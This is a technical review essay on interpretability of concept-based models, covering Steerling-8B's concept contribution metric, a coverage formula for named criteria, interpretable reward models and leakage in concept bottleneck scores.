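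Concept contribution, the paper's headline measure, counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't measure how much of Steerling-8B's output an auditor could explain with names. In our example, concept contribution is (4.1 + 2.0)/7.0, or 87 per cent, almost the same as Steerling-8B's value, but the named concepts contribute only 59 per cent.

The measure also adds up absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still count. If the known concepts contributed 5 to a logit, the unknown concepts contributed −5 and the residual contributed 7, the logit would be 7, equal to the residual alone, but concept contribution would be 10/17, or 59 per cent.

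### What the concept module costs

The simplest way to measure how much the module worsens performance is to train models with and without it. Madsen and colleagues did this for ordinary next-token models and for models that fill in masked tokens, over a thousandfold range of compute. At each level of compute, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss.

Each tenfold increase in compute reduced this loss by about 13 per cent for plain next-token models and 15 per cent for those with concepts. For masked-token models, the reductions were 11.5 and 15.3 per cent. The concept models thus improved slightly faster, so any penalty from adding concepts shrank with scale. As the paper acknowledges, much of this advantage may arise because the concept module handicaps the smallest models most. The list of concepts is the same size in every model, so the module takes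 up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters and 4 per cent of Steerling-8B.

The fits become less reliable when we extrapolate them. One estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. For masked-token models, adding concepts lowers this estimate from 2.66 to 1.94, although a concept module can't make text inherently more predictable. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the 1.94 estimate runs from about 0.14 to 2.47. The same formula did predict Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72, which means the model gave the correct tokens roughly 10 per cent less probability than predicted.

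The paper reports that the full-size model's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of those of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. According to the announcement, Steerling-8B also beat LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, both from 2023, on average across seven benchmarks. These are good results for the training budget, but the models also differ in their data and training methods. Measuring how the concept module affects benchmark scores at this size would require a second Steerling-8B trained without it.

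Some of the gap may have other causes. After pretraining, the model scored 0.298 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 0.25. Madsen and colleagues attribute the low score to a schedule that masked too many tokens late in training. Training on just 10 billion more tokens, with lighter masking and a better mix of data, raised the score to 0.416.

They also trained a version without the residual, in one of a series of trials with models of about a billion parameters. Concept contribution rose to 100 per cent by construction, but the language model became so much worse that they kept the residual. Guide Labs had reported in February that removing the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. One would expect a model trained without a residual to perform better than one that loses it afterwards, so the results are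 hard to reconcile. The difference in size or the choice of benchmarks may explain the discrepancy. Both experiments left the unnamed concepts in place, so neither shows how well the model works with named concepts alone.

### Steering with built-in directions

Steerling-8B already uses its concept embeddings, so they might work better for steering than directions extracted from an ordinary model. Madsen and colleagues tested this late in pretraining by adding the embeddings of 72 random concepts to the hidden state during generation. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well it was written. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

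| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than prompting did, but it greatly reduced quality. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The paper attributes this to the fact that the model had not been trained with added concept directions. The next stage of training therefore included a steering phase.

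The exact sum couldn't have prevented this failure, because it predicts only the effect of changing a score after the last layer. The steering method also adds the embedding in earlier layers, and the layers in between can transform it or not use it.

Even at the last step, an exact edit can have unwanted effects. Subtracting "academic and commercial publishing" lowered the logits of publishing words, as intended, but raised those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because their output weights point partly away from the concept's embedding. An embedding therefore raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others, while its name usually describes only the tokens it raises. Madsen and colleagues prevented the unwanted increases by subtracting only the positive contributions to the logits.

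### What the exact sum leaves unexplained

A concept's contribution to the logit explains the last step of the computation, but not how the earlier layers computed the concept's score. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan, and the largest contribution comes from "credit risk". The earlier layers may have raised that score because of the applicant's postcode. An auditor could correctly conclude from the sum that credit risk lowered the chance of approval, but would not learn that the postcode had raised the credit risk score. Madsen and colleagues claim only to answer specific questions about the output, not to explain every neuron or attention head.

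A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, goes further and argues that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong for the last step, where changing a concept's nonzero contribution changes the logit. But the objection is plausible for the earlier layers, which could determine the output some other way and then produce concept scores that satisfy the labels and lead to that output.

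Steerling-8B has 101,000 unknown concepts, three times as many as its named ones, and they have to be interpreted after training, like the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50 that the company considers understandable. In the same post, Guide Labs objects to methods applied after training because of the rotation problem. That problem also affects Steerling-8B's unknown concepts, because the reconstruction loss specifies what they should add up to but not how to divide that total among them.

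All the measurements of Steerling-8B given here come from Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the result, and there seem to be no independent evaluations. The weights are public, so an outsider could begin one by calculating the share of each logit that comes from the named concepts alone.

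## How much predictive power is lost by keeping only named concepts?

The published figures for Steerling-8B don't measure how well its named concepts predict on their own. To measure this for any set of named concepts, we have to compare how well the concepts alone and the full model predict the same thing on the same texts.

### The coverage formula

Coverage is the share of the full model's advantage over guessing that the named concepts keep:

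coverage = (named − chance) / (full − chance).

Suppose the task is to predict which stories readers will upvote. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.50, a predictor given only the named concepts' scores reaches 0.71, and the full model reaches 0.80. Coverage is the predictor's gain over chance divided by the full model's, which is 0.21/0.30, or 70 per cent. We subtract chance because otherwise guessing would have 63 per cent coverage, and the named concepts 89 per cent. The formula also works with accuracy, and with the share of variance explained, for which chance is zero.

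Coverage does not change if a random share e of the test labels is wrong and the two classes are equally common, because every AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10 per cent wrong labels, an AUROC of 0.71 falls to 0.668 and one of 0.80 falls to 0.74. The gap between the two predictors shrinks from 0.09 to 0.072, but coverage is still 70 per cent. Wrong labels in the training data can change coverage, since they can harm one predictor more than the other.

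The coverage formula is unreliable when the full model barely beats chance. If the full model scores 0.55 and the named concepts score 0.53, coverage is 60 per cent, but an error of 0.02 in the named concepts' score could move it to 20 or 100 per cent. Coverage also depends on which full model we choose. If a better model raises the full score from 0.80 to 0.85, coverage falls to 60 per cent even though the named concepts haven't changed.

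### Variance explained

In the example from the first section, the named directions accounted for more of the hidden state than of the logit. The opposite can also happen, as in *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on harmful requests. In this benchmark, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts to an AI assistant. Language models then scored each prompt on about 60 named features, such as "child harm", "criminal activities" and "right to education", and a regression kept the 42 most useful for predicting the ratings.

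For comparison, Li and colleagues averaged the last-layer hidden states of Qwen3-4B over each prompt and found their principal components, which have no names.

| Predictors | Variance of hidden states | Variance of ratings explained |
|---|---|---|
| 42 named features | – | 27.3% |
| First 42 components | 64% | 33.9% |
| 70 components chosen from the first 119 | 95% (all 119) | 39.1% |

If we take 39.1 per cent as the full score, the named features cover 70 per cent of it and the first 42 components cover 87 per cent. The 42 components do this even though they leave out more than a third of the variance in the hidden states, because the omitted variance mostly concerns things that don't affect how harmful people find a prompt.

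Li and colleagues use few prompts for fits of this size and report no held-out prompts. With ordinary regression, 42 random predictors would on average fit 28 per cent of the variation in mean ratings across 150 prompts, and 70 would fit 47 per cent. The 39.1 per cent is therefore probably too high, which makes the coverage of the named features look too low. Comparing 42 named features with 42 components gives a coverage of 27.3/33.9, or 81 per cent. That figure may be slightly too high, because the regression picked the best 42 of about 60 features, whereas the components were the first 42.

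### Completeness scores

Researchers who extract concepts from a classifier often report completeness, meaning whether the concepts are enough to recover the classifier's decisions. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) measure it with recovery accuracy. They rebuild the hidden state from the concepts alone, run the model's remaining layers on it, and count the share of texts whose predicted class stays the same. They prefer this to reconstruction error because later layers may discard parts of the hidden state that don't matter for the class. A set of concepts can therefore be complete even if it rebuilds the state poorly.

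Recovery accuracy compares the rebuilt model with the original instead of with the correct answers, so it can differ a lot from coverage. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half of 100 texts, a yes-or-no classifier is right on 80 of them, and the rebuilt model agrees with the classifier on 85. If the 15 disagreements are all on texts the classifier got right, the rebuilt model is right on 65, and coverage is 0.15/0.30, or 50 per cent. If they are all on texts it got wrong, the rebuilt model is right on 95, and coverage is 150 per cent.

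Recovery accuracy also doesn't subtract chance. If a classifier labels 90 per cent of texts "harmless", a predictor using concepts that carry no information can still match it 90 per cent of the time by always predicting "harmless", even though its AUROC would be 0.5 and its coverage zero. An auditor who wants to know whether the concepts reproduce the model's decisions should look at completeness alongside the score a constant answer would get. Coverage better measures how much performance a developer would give up by using only the concepts.

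### Named criteria for human preferences

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues applied the coverage formula, which they call "articulated share", to judgements in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Their dataset has 2.8 million texts, 317 million recorded judgements and 42 prediction tasks. The judgements are decisions people had made independently of the study, such as accepting a paper, merging a change to a program, putting an article on a homepage or upvoting a joke.

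For each task they compared three kinds of predictor:

- Programs compute properties of the text, such as its length or whether a code change makes a failing test pass.
- Named criteria add rubrics, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" for a mathematical answer. A language model reads the whole text and scores it on each rubric.
- The full model is Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict the judgement from the text. In one version it also receives the criteria's scores, and the better version counts.

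The researchers used four automated methods to propose criteria, mostly by showing a language model examples with their outcomes and asking what might explain the outcomes. One method trains a sparse autoencoder, keeps the features that best predict the outcome and has a language model name them. The researchers also drew on about 53,000 criteria that people had written for other purposes. They then refined the wording of each rubric, using measures such as whether repeated scoring gave the same result, and selected the most useful rubrics for each task.

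The table shows some of the results. The first three columns of numbers are AUROCs, and the last applies the formula above.

| Judgement predicted | Programs | Named criteria | Full model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Acceptance of a paper | – | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Code change merged | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
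| Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Mathematics answer accepted | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Article placed on a homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Story picked for a best-of list | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | 113% |

The named criteria covered at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, fiction and peer review. The figure for the best-of list is 113 per cent only because the full model scored slightly lower than the criteria, and that difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the full model's score.

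The researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs recovered little of the predictive power, but rubrics for qualities such as misdirection and "virality", or how widely a joke might spread, recovered most of it. A person might struggle to apply the virality rubric. The criteria are therefore "named" in the sense that a language model can use the names, which doesn't guarantee that an auditor can check the scores.

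Spangher and colleagues report that 28 of the tasks have a full model, so the comparisons between fields are based on those tasks. Each full model comes from a single training run.

### Estimating the criteria not yet found

For story upvotes, it seems unlikely that coverage is low only because nobody has thought of the right criteria yet. Increasing the number of criteria from eight to 144 raised AUROC from 0.607 to 0.665 and coverage from 37 to 57 per cent. The fitted curve levels off at an AUROC of 0.668, so an unlimited number of criteria would add about one percentage point of coverage.

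Spangher and colleagues also estimated the value of undiscovered criteria with capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If most of the animals in a trap already carry a mark from an earlier catch, few remain uncaught. Here the "animals" are criteria. Suppose the latest round of the search raised the AUROC by G, and a share μ of its proposals had never come up before. The bound on what further rounds could add is

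Gμ / (1 − μ).

We get the same expression by assuming that each later round adds μ times as much as the one before, because the later rounds then add G(μ + μ² + μ³ + …) in total. With G = 0.004 and μ = 0.6, the bound is 0.006. If 90 per cent of the proposals are still new (μ = 0.9), it rises to 0.036.

The method assumes that the search finds the more valuable criteria first. To test this, the researchers cut seven searches short at a total of 30 points and compared the bound at each point with the improvement from later rounds. The bound held every time. It still can't rule out a rare but very valuable criterion that the language models never propose. Also, no expert in any of the fields wrote rubrics for the study.

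The paper's bounds only partly support its general conclusion that more criteria would not close the gaps. The bound exceeds 0.05 in five of the ten tasks that have one, and in four of those five it is larger than the gap between the criteria and the full model. For press releases that journalists picked up, for example, the gap is 0.025 and the bound is 0.130. More criteria could in principle close the gap in those four tasks. The conclusion is more secure for citations, the fifth task, because the gap there is 0.164, which is larger than the bound.

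Better scoring of the existing criteria would help only a little. Spangher and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that using an ideal language model as the judge would yield a gain of at most 0.031. They also tried other ways of combining the scores, including decision trees and neural networks, but these didn't improve the result.

A further test shows that the full model uses information the criteria lack. The researchers used the criteria's scores to predict the full model's output for story upvotes, then kept the part of the output that the scores couldn't predict. Adding this part to the criteria raised the AUROC from 0.665 to 0.773, which closes 85 per cent of the gap with the full model.

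### Confounds in the full model

Some of the extra information may be unrelated to quality. A story might get more upvotes because its author posted it at a good time of day or in response to a popular prompt, and the text can contain traces of both. If the full model uses these traces, the gap will be too wide and coverage too low.

Spangher and colleagues searched for these confounds with statistical tests and had a language model judge whether each suspicious feature concerned the quality of the work. To test the search, they planted artefacts, such as a footnote mark on 55 per cent of the successful jokes and 15 per cent of the others, and the search found all of them. They dealt with each confound by deleting it from the text, comparing only texts that shared it, or subtracting its estimated effect from each predictor's score.

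The strictest version of this check subtracts everything in the full model's score that a linear combination of the known confounds can predict. After this subtraction, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria on only three of 13 tasks: story upvotes, citations, and whether an agency agreed with a public comment. Its lead on the last task was only 0.005.

| Judgement predicted | Full model | After subtraction | Coverage before | Coverage after |
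|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | 0.792 | 0.737 | 57% | 70% |
| Citations of a paper | 0.888 | 0.773 | 58% | 82% |
| Acceptance of a paper | 0.777 | 0.654 | 61% | 109% |

The coverage figures after subtraction overstate how much the named concepts cover. Longer stories may really be better, so removing everything correlated with length may also remove some real differences in quality. The comparison also appears to use the criteria's unadjusted scores. Spangher and colleagues therefore regard the ten tasks in which the full model lost its lead as uninformative. But they accept that much of the full model's advantage in predicting acceptance overlaps with the confounds, which alone predict acceptance with an AUROC of 0.690, better than the criteria do. The true coverage is probably between 57 and 70 per cent for story upvotes, but the range for acceptance is too wide to be very informative.

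Other explanations accounted for less of the gaps. A shared list of criteria might fail if different subfields valued opposite things, so the researchers built separate criteria models for the subfields of eight tasks. This didn't close the gap, which for story upvotes was 0.126 with separate models and 0.124 with a shared one. The gap was also no larger for texts that Llama could have seen during its original training. The researchers also tested explanations such as noise in the labels and in the judge's scores, and report that nothing they tried closed more than 0.025 of the gap.

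### What this implies for a concept basis

The judge applies these criteria by reading the full text with the rubric, whereas a named-concept direction gives a linear reading of what the model has already computed in its hidden state. The study therefore measures how much of a preference can be described in words. A set of directions must also measure what those words refer to.

If each direction measured only the concept it is named after, we would expect a set of directions to have about the same coverage as a good judge scoring the same concepts, or somewhat less where a concept isn't linear or the contrasting texts were poor. For story upvotes, even well-built directions would then miss at least three-tenths of the predictable preference. This expectation is rough, and the directions could cover more, since they might measure a concept more finely than a judge's score does.

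Directions can also reach a higher coverage even if all their names are wrong, because only the space they span matters to a linear predictor, as with Bidusa and Markovitch's concept layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, any 4,096 independent directions have a coverage of 100 per cent compared with a linear probe on the full state. The 1,036 directions that Scherbakov and colleagues built from stories can span a quarter of the dimensions of that state. If a concept basis does much better than judged criteria with the same names, an auditor should suspect that its scores carry information beyond the named concepts.

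The right comparison for a concept basis is a probe trained on the full hidden state from the same layer. Comparing the basis with a fine-tuned model, as in the study, would count any gain from fine-tuning as a loss from keeping only named concepts.

### Reward models with named concepts

Developers use reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer, to train chatbots. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built one that has to work through ten named concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and verbosity. A network scores an answer on each concept, and a second network sets the weight of each concept for the prompt at hand. The reward is

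w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀,

where the c's are the answer's scores and the w's are the weights. A question about medicines could give safety a high weight, for example, and a request for a poem could give it a low one.

GPT-4o labeled which of two answers was better on each concept. Labels cost money, so Laguna and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which ones to collect. The best method chose the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty the most, and the concept scores became accurate faster than with random choice. But the preference predictions were about equally accurate with every method.

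Their experiment compares labelling methods but doesn't compare the bottleneck with an unrestricted reward model, so it gives no figure for coverage. It shows that concept scores can match their names better without predicting preferences better. This may be because the preference labels are noisy, which the researchers consider likely. It may also be because the concept scores are trained on preferences as well as concept labels, so they may carry useful information before they match their names.

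### Experts that get their names later

A developer can instead let a reward model learn its own components and try to make them easy to describe. This loses less accuracy because the components don't have to match a list of named concepts. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models with several "experts", each a linear direction that scores the hidden state. A router weights the experts according to the prompt. Like the preference directions of Eldagla and colleagues, the experts come from preference data without concept labels.

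With ordinary training, the router gave all the experts nearly equal weight, and the experts behaved almost identically. Wang and colleagues added three training penalties to make the router rely on few experts per prompt, make it use all the experts equally often overall, and keep the experts' outputs uncorrelated. They used data from 16 online forums, grouped into four subject areas. With the penalties, 85 per cent of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert came from that expert's main area, up from 61 per cent.

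The table gives results on a larger collection of preferences. Guessing is right half the time, so the last column divides each model's percentage points above 50 by the ordinary mixture's.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Share of advantage kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 84.82% | 100% |
| Mixture with the three penalties | 83.78% | 97% |
| Single direction, no experts | 83.52% | 96% |
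| SARM, built on SAE features | 75.72% | 74% |
| WIMHF, built on SAE features | 60.43% | 30% |

The penalties reduced accuracy more on the forum data, from 72.88 to 70.18 per cent. The lower accuracy keeps 88 per cent of the advantage but is slightly worse than that of a single direction without experts. Most of the drop came from the two broadest subject areas, where the router often did not give the most weight to the best expert.

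The two models built on sparse autoencoder features lost far more predictive power. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features work less well for predicting preferences because developers train the autoencoders separately, before they know what the reward model will need. The systems also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of using these features.

The prediction behind the 97 per cent figure still uses each expert's full direction, so the figure doesn't measure coverage by named concepts. A language model named each expert afterwards from the 20 prompts that activated it most. Its descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the router's weights on new prompts, so they account for roughly 14 per cent of the variation in those weights. They also describe only when the model uses an expert, not what the expert rewards. An auditor who reads "asks to solve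 a competitive mathematics problem" learns which prompts the expert handles, but not whether it rewards short proofs or confident ones.

The components were useful when people's preferences changed. Wang and colleagues took seven preferences, such as humour and scientific rigour, and adjusted only the router's weights, using 50 examples of each. The accuracy of the model with penalties rose by 26 points to 72 per cent, while the ordinary mixture gained 10 points and reached 53 per cent. ArmoRM, an earlier reward model with experts trained on named attributes, gained less than one point and reached 43 per cent. On humour it stayed at 14 per cent, usually choosing the less entertaining answer. We would expect this result if none of its named attributes rewarded humour, because reweighting a fixed list of concepts can't add a missing one, although ArmoRM also uses a different underlying model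 and different training data.

### When the loss is small and when it is large

In the preference study, named criteria covered the most where experts had picked a few winners and the least where crowds had voted. The gap in coverage also tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement (rank correlation 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this with what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, the norms that a group shares but changes too often to write down. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that editors and juries may have to justify their choices, and so favour reasons they can state.

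Two people then looked at 50 texts per task that scored high under the full model but not under the criteria. They most often mentioned clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty. All of these have names, so the part of a preference that the criteria miss isn't always hard to name. Novelty depends on what other people have already written, so a judge who sees one text at a time can't assess it well, whereas the full model was trained on thousands of comparable texts. To raise coverage, one could try comparing each text with earlier ones before adding more named criteria.

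Coverage also falls when one list of criteria is used for several groups with different rules. For posts that moderators had removed from four online communities, the criteria had an AUROC of 0.606 and the full model 0.889, a coverage of 27 per cent. Spangher and colleagues note that criteria fitted within each community give substantially higher coverage. Splitting by subfield didn't help in the earlier test on story upvotes, so splitting the data is worthwhile only where the groups apply different standards.

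The loss is likely to be largest when a model generates text, because the next word can depend on almost anything, not just the few concepts that may be enough for a single judgement. A smaller version of Steerling-8B performed much worse when trained without a residual, even though it kept its unnamed concepts.

High average coverage doesn't guarantee good individual decisions. On a mathematics forum, the named criteria covered 92 per cent of the predictable preference for which answer the asker would accept, and 74 per cent for how many votes an answer would get. Yet using the criteria instead of the full model to pick the winner among answers to one question lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points for accepted answers and only 1 for votes. Answers to the same question are often close in quality, so a small error in the scores can change which one comes first. An auditor using named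 concepts to choose between similar options should measure the loss on those choices directly.

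## Do named dimensions carry only what their names say?

High coverage is useful to an auditor only if the scores measure what their names describe. If a score also carries information that its name doesn't describe, a predictor can use that information while the report shows only the name. Researchers have studied this leakage mostly in image classifiers.

### A sports score that reveals gender

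Suppose a website's editor puts 90 per cent of sports posts by men on the front page, 38 per cent of sports posts by women, and 20 per cent of posts on other subjects. Half of all posts are about sports, and men and women write equal numbers of each kind. Someone who knows only a post's subject should guess that each sports post made the front page, which is right 64 per cent of the time, and that each other post did not, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Their overall accuracy is 72 per cent.

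Suppose a model gives men's sports posts a "sports" score of 0.95, women's sports posts 0.85, and everything else 0.05. The score detects sports perfectly. But a predictor with a threshold of 0.9 will accept only the men's sports posts, which raises its accuracy to 78 per cent. When it rejects a woman's sports post, the report will show that the sports score was too low and will not mention gender.

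The leak also raises coverage. Always answering "no" is right 58 per cent of the time. If the full model reaches 78 per cent, the true sports label covers 70 per cent of that 20-point gain, while the leaky score covers all of it.

This happens because the list of concepts is incomplete. If gender had its own score, also encoding it in the sports score wouldn't improve the predictions. Without a gender score, training on the outcome rewards the model for encoding gender wherever it can, and training on the concept labels does little to prevent it. Under the usual loss, giving women's sports posts 0.99 and men's 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the loss per woman's post, compared with giving both 0.999.

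Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire input and still meet the requirement.

### How much do models leak?

In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measure leakage as surplus accuracy, which is the model's accuracy minus that of the best predictor that uses the true concepts. They count negative results as zero. In the example, the surplus is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06.

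Other measures use mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two. Concept-task leakage means that a score reveals more about the outcome than the true concept label does. Our sports label reveals 0.15 bits about the editor's decision, and the leaky score reveals 0.26. Inter-concept leakage means that a score reveals more about another concept than the true label does. Our score reveals 0.5 bits about gender, because it identifies the author's gender for half the posts, while the sports label reveals none. In real models we can only estimate these quantities, because a concept's representation is usually continuous and may consist of many numbers.

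Surplus accuracy is easier to calculate. Kalampalikis and colleagues used small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, with eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so the true concepts don't distinguish them. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies for pictures of 50 kinds of animals with only nine concepts. We can calculate the surplus from these in the same way.

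| Model | Clothing, accuracy | Surplus | Animals, accuracy | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 60.0% | – | 76.2% | – |
| Standard bottleneck, graded scores | 91.2% | 31.2 | – | – |
| Concept embeddings | – | – | 91.9% | 15.7 |
| Hard bottleneck, rounded scores | – | – | 68.2% | 0 |
| Autoregressive bottleneck, rounded scores | 52.3% | 0 | – | – |
| Stochastic bottleneck, rounded scores | 57.7% | 0 | 68.4% | 0 |
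| Unrestricted classifier | 92.7% | – | 92.5% | – |

Concept embeddings represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. The autoregressive and stochastic models account for relationships between concepts. If a linear classifier isn't the best predictor from the true concepts, the table somewhat overstates the surplus.

With eight concepts, the standard bottleneck came within two points of the unrestricted classifier. Its concept predictions were 96.7 per cent accurate, so an auditor who checked only whether each score detects its concept would have found little wrong.

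A surplus of zero doesn't rule out leakage. In Marcou and colleagues' test on birds with 22 concepts, a classifier given the true concepts reached 84.9 per cent accuracy, concept embeddings 64.8 per cent and the hard bottleneck 47.9 per cent. The embeddings have no surplus over the true concepts, but they beat the hard bottleneck by 17 points. Both detect the concepts about equally well, so the most likely explanation is that the embeddings contain extra information.

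### Making the scores stricter

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, which removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. A rounded score can still leak if it is wrong, for example if it gives women's sports posts a 0, but then its accuracy as a sports detector falls and an auditor can see the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) states that rounded scores leak more than graded ones. This conflicts with the figures above and with Espinosa Zarlenga's description of the study the survey cites.

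Almudévar and colleagues keep graded scores but add a penalty that makes each score predictable from its concept label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, on the scale used before scores are converted to values between 0 and 1. On that scale, the men's score of 0.95 is 2.94 and the women's score of 0.85 is 1.73. Their squared distances from the target of 3 are 0.003 and 1.6, so the penalty pushes the women's score up towards the men's. The method also adds random noise to the scores, which makes any small remaining difference harder to use.

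Kalampalikis and colleagues instead limit which concepts can influence each answer. In their model, CREAM, the developer draws a graph of permitted links and the network omits all others, so "T-shirt" can depend on "tops" but not on "shoes". On the clothing pictures, a version without limits on the links from concepts to answers had a surplus of 30.3 points. Adding the limits reduced the surplus to zero. This wouldn't fix our sports score, because the link from "sports" to the front page is legitimate and would still carry information about gender.

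When the list of concepts is incomplete, removing leakage also removes information the predictor was using. Accuracy in our example would return to 72 per cent. CREAM reached only 57.1 per cent on the clothing pictures when it used concepts alone.

### Correcting a leaky score by hand

To correct a concept's score, a person needs numbers that stand for "present" and "absent". Developers commonly use the 95th percentile of the concept's scores in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". In our example, these are 0.95 and 0.05.

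Suppose a person confirms that a woman's sports post is about sports. The post's score changes from 0.85 to 0.95 and the prediction changes from "no" to "yes", although the person has only agreed with the model. Confirming the subject of every post lowers accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent. Kalampalikis and colleagues saw the same pattern on the clothing pictures. As they corrected more concepts, the standard bottleneck's accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, the most that the true concepts allow.

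Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, studied corrections to concept scores using pictures of fictional robots whose type follows a known rule about their body parts. They compared the concepts in that rule with concepts labelled automatically by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table shows accuracy before and after they replaced all uncertain concept scores with the true values.

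| Model | Rule's concepts, before | After | Machine-labelled, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 92.0% | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concept embeddings | 84.2% | 89.2% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 86.8% | 90.2% | 82.1% | 73.8% |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 87.3% | 91.0% | 83.8% | 72.9% |

True corrections helped every model that had learned the rule's concepts, but harmed three of the four that had learned machine-labelled ones. (For the machine-labelled set, the standard bottleneck was a variant designed for automatic labels.) Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether the harm might have arisen because CLIP's labels were wrong, so that the models had learned different concepts from the ones in the corrections. They "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changed none of the yes-or-no answers, yet accuracy fell by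 a similar amount. They conclude that the models relied on leakage in the exact scores. Some of the drop could also have occurred because the predictor had rarely seen rounded values in training.

This test needs no concept labels, so an auditor can run it on any model whose scores can be edited. But a model with leakage can still pass. The concept embeddings lost almost nothing because the procedure found scores to correct in only about 5 per cent of the robots.

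Corrections can also fail because the concept that matters isn't on the list. When the training data covered only six of the ten types of feet, none of the four models outperformed an unrestricted classifier, even with perfect corrections. The concept embeddings contained the missing information, but in a form that a predictor trained on familiar feet couldn't use reliably. A probe trained on robots with the unfamiliar feet identified their foot shape with 99 per cent accuracy, while probes trained on familiar feet managed only 30 to 90 per cent on the same robots.

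How much corrections help also depends on the person or model making them. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80 per cent of the time, but the standard bottleneck got 42 per cent of the possible gain from the expert's corrections and 11 per cent from the language model's. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

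### The case for useful leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that named scores can contain more than their names say, but argues that trying to eliminate all of this leakage is a mistake. Most real concept lists are incomplete, and a model restricted to them may be too inaccurate to use. The better aim is "benign" leakage, which adds the missing information without interfering with corrections.

The definition splits the model's representation of each concept i into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction overwrites, and a remainder Rᵢ. Let X be the input, Y the outcome, C the true concepts, R all the remainders, and Ĉ the model's representations. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

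- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything in the input that helps predict the outcome once the true concepts are known.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What a concept adds to the prediction, beyond the other concepts, is in the part that a correction overwrites.

Here I(A; B | C) is the information that A and B share once C is known, and the subscript −i means all concepts except i. Our sports score fails both conditions because it is a single number with no remainder, and correcting it also overwrites gender. A model that stored sports and gender in separate numbers could meet both conditions.

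Even then, the predictor might ignore the sports number. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a training loss that measures the error in the final prediction when every concept is set to its true value. (Teacher forcing in Steerling-8B similarly trains the model with correct concept labels.) This loss directly encourages sufficiency. Localisation is harder to enforce, but the essay suggests that it follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere. The essay supports this with an ordinary bird classifier that was never trained to predict concepts. After training with the new loss, the classifier responded to corrections, and the neurons chosen to stand for concepts detected them with an average AUROC of 0.81.

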